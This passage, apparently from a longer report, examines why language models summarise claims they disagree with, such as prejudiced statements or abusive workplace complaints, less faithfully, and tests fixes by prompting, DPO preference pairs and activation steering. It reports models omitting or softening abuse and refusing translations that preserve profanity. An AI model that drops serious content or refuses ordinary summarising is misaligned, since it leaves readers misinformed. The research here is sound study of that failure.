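Gemma-3 12B had often reported a prejudiced claim accurately and then added a separate note that the claim was wrong. These summaries counted as faithful. The instruction banned all comments, and these notes disappeared. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the 26.3-point drop to this.

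The lost notes probably explain only part of the drop in faithfulness. Deleting the notes alone would have left those summaries faithful, so the model must also have changed how it reported the claims. Gemma-3 12B's faithful summaries of prejudiced claims also fell by 74, although it had added notes to only about 60 of its 940 summaries of rejected claims. And Gemma-3 27B, which had used such notes even more often, became more faithful under the same instruction.

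A better prompt might tell the model to summarise accurately and let it add a separate note. For a complaint, the prompt should also cover omissions, for example: "Report every threat, slur and insult, including who said it and to whom. Describe slurs without repeating them. If you leave anything serious out, say so." Nobody seems to have tested such a prompt on abusive documents. It might backfire with some models, since Llama 3.1 8B refused more translations when told to preserve profanity. An organisation could test the prompt on a few dozen old complaints by comparing the summaries with the originals.

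### Rewarding faithful summaries in training

A developer can change how the model is trained. Zahraei and colleagues built 1,119 new preference pairs in which the better answer was always a faithful summary of a claim the model rejects. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model before preference training, they ran DPO on these pairs instead of the original ones. The table compares the share of faithful summaries at each stage.

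| Version of Tulu-3 8B | Accepted claims | Rejected claims | Rejected safety-related claims | FaithGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 94.7% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 6.3 points |
| After the original DPO | 95.7% | 74.1% | 55.2% | 21.6 points |
| After DPO on the new pairs | 97.4% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 10.7 points |

The new pairs halved the gap, and nearly all of the improvement was on safety-related claims. The gain over the original DPO was large for prejudice and health misinformation.

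But the gap was still wider than before any preference training, so the new pairs avoided most of the damage from the original DPO without making the model better at reporting rejected claims than it was at the start. The small number of pairs may also explain part of the result. The original DPO used a large and varied collection, and less preference training might do less damage whatever the pairs reward. A control run on 1,119 of the original pairs would show how much the faithful examples contributed.

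Zahraei and colleagues didn't measure how the new training affected the model's safety or its general abilities. The original DPO was supposed to improve both, so a developer would need to know what the model had lost. A practical version would probably mix faithful summaries into the usual preference data instead of replacing it. To help with complaints, the preference pairs would also have to include abusive documents and rank a specific description of the abuse above a vague one.

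### Steering the model as it writes

Steering leaves both the prompt and the training alone. It changes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers at each layer of the network, while the model writes. Researchers first find a direction in those numbers that separates two kinds of text. They can then push the state $h$ along that direction $v$, or remove the part of the state that lies along it:

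$$h' = h+\lambda v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

$\lambda$ is the strength of the push, and the second formula assumes that $v$ has length 1. Real states have thousands of numbers, but in an example with only two, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) gives (0, 4).

Braun and colleagues found a direction for toxicity by comparing a model's internal states on 100 toxic texts and 100 harmless texts on the same subjects. When they pushed Llama 8B towards toxicity, the quality of its summaries fell sharply at strengths above 1, but toxicity did not rise until about 2, when the model began to repeat toxic words in loops. When they also prompted a smaller model, Llama 3B, to use toxic language, it wrote toxic summaries at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown in quality.

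Steering a model away from toxicity is more relevant to cleaning up a summary, but it had no measurable effect because the sources contained almost no toxicity. The side effects of steering are still a reason for caution. Steering the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative. If the reverse holds, steering a model away from toxicity could make a serious complaint sound less serious. Strong steering towards a positive or negative tone also led models to add events that weren't in the source.

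Prompts changed the summaries less than steering did, at least in small models, but hardly affected their quality. That makes a prompt the safer choice for a summary that might lead to a disciplinary hearing.

Zahraei and colleagues looked for a different direction in Gemma-3 27B, one that separates the model's internal states on documents with a rejected claim from those on matching documents with an accepted claim. Steering along it raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% in a test of 100 cases. The improvement is too large to be chance, but it collapsed when they roughly doubled the steering strength that had worked best.

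They also tried removing the direction entirely, on 30 hand-picked safety-related documents. Removal made 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries faithful and one of the 18 faithful summaries unfaithful. This result is less reliable, because the selection was supposed to include only documents that the model had summarised unfaithfully, yet 18 of the 30 summaries counted as faithful from the start. The researchers had also scored the summaries by matching keywords. When a language model scored them instead, removal fixed only 4 of 6 unfaithful summaries.

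The direction seems to concern style more than honesty. One end is linked to "according" and its translations in more than ten languages, and the other to words such as "despite", "unfortunately" and "although". Steering may therefore help by shifting the model's wording from objecting to reporting. That would suit the warehouse complaint, where "according to the employee" is the right wording. But the experiment was about claims the model disputes, so it's unclear whether steering would restore a threat the model had left out. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have.

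### What developers allow

Developers' written rules could settle whether a model should summarise abusive text at all. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and its goals include both empowering users and preventing serious harm. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, outlines how an earlier version treated requests to transform text that the user supplies, which would include summarising it:

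| Type of content | Could the model transform a user's text? |
|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | No |
| Dangerous information and sensitive personal data | Yes |
| Erotica and gore | Yes |

Separate rules were to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups and not to engage in abuse. A summary that describes a supervisor's slur breaks neither rule, but a model that confuses reporting abuse with committing it might still apply them to the complaint.

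OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and asks models to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. A personnel officer who types "summarise this" wants to know what happened, so faithfulness to intent favours reporting the death threat. Harm minimisation might favour leaving out the slur itself. A summary that describes the abuse without quoting it satisfies both values.

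In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in practice, so the permission to transform a user's text has probably survived. He also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves models with little guidance on difficult cases. Summarising an abusive complaint is one such case, because the model has to decide how much of the abuse to report and in what words.

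The rules on transforming text also allow a model to summarise a text without requiring a full summary. A model that reduced the warehouse complaint to a stock error would not have broken them. A more useful rule would require a model to add a note when it leaves something serious out of a summary, so that the reader knows to open the original.
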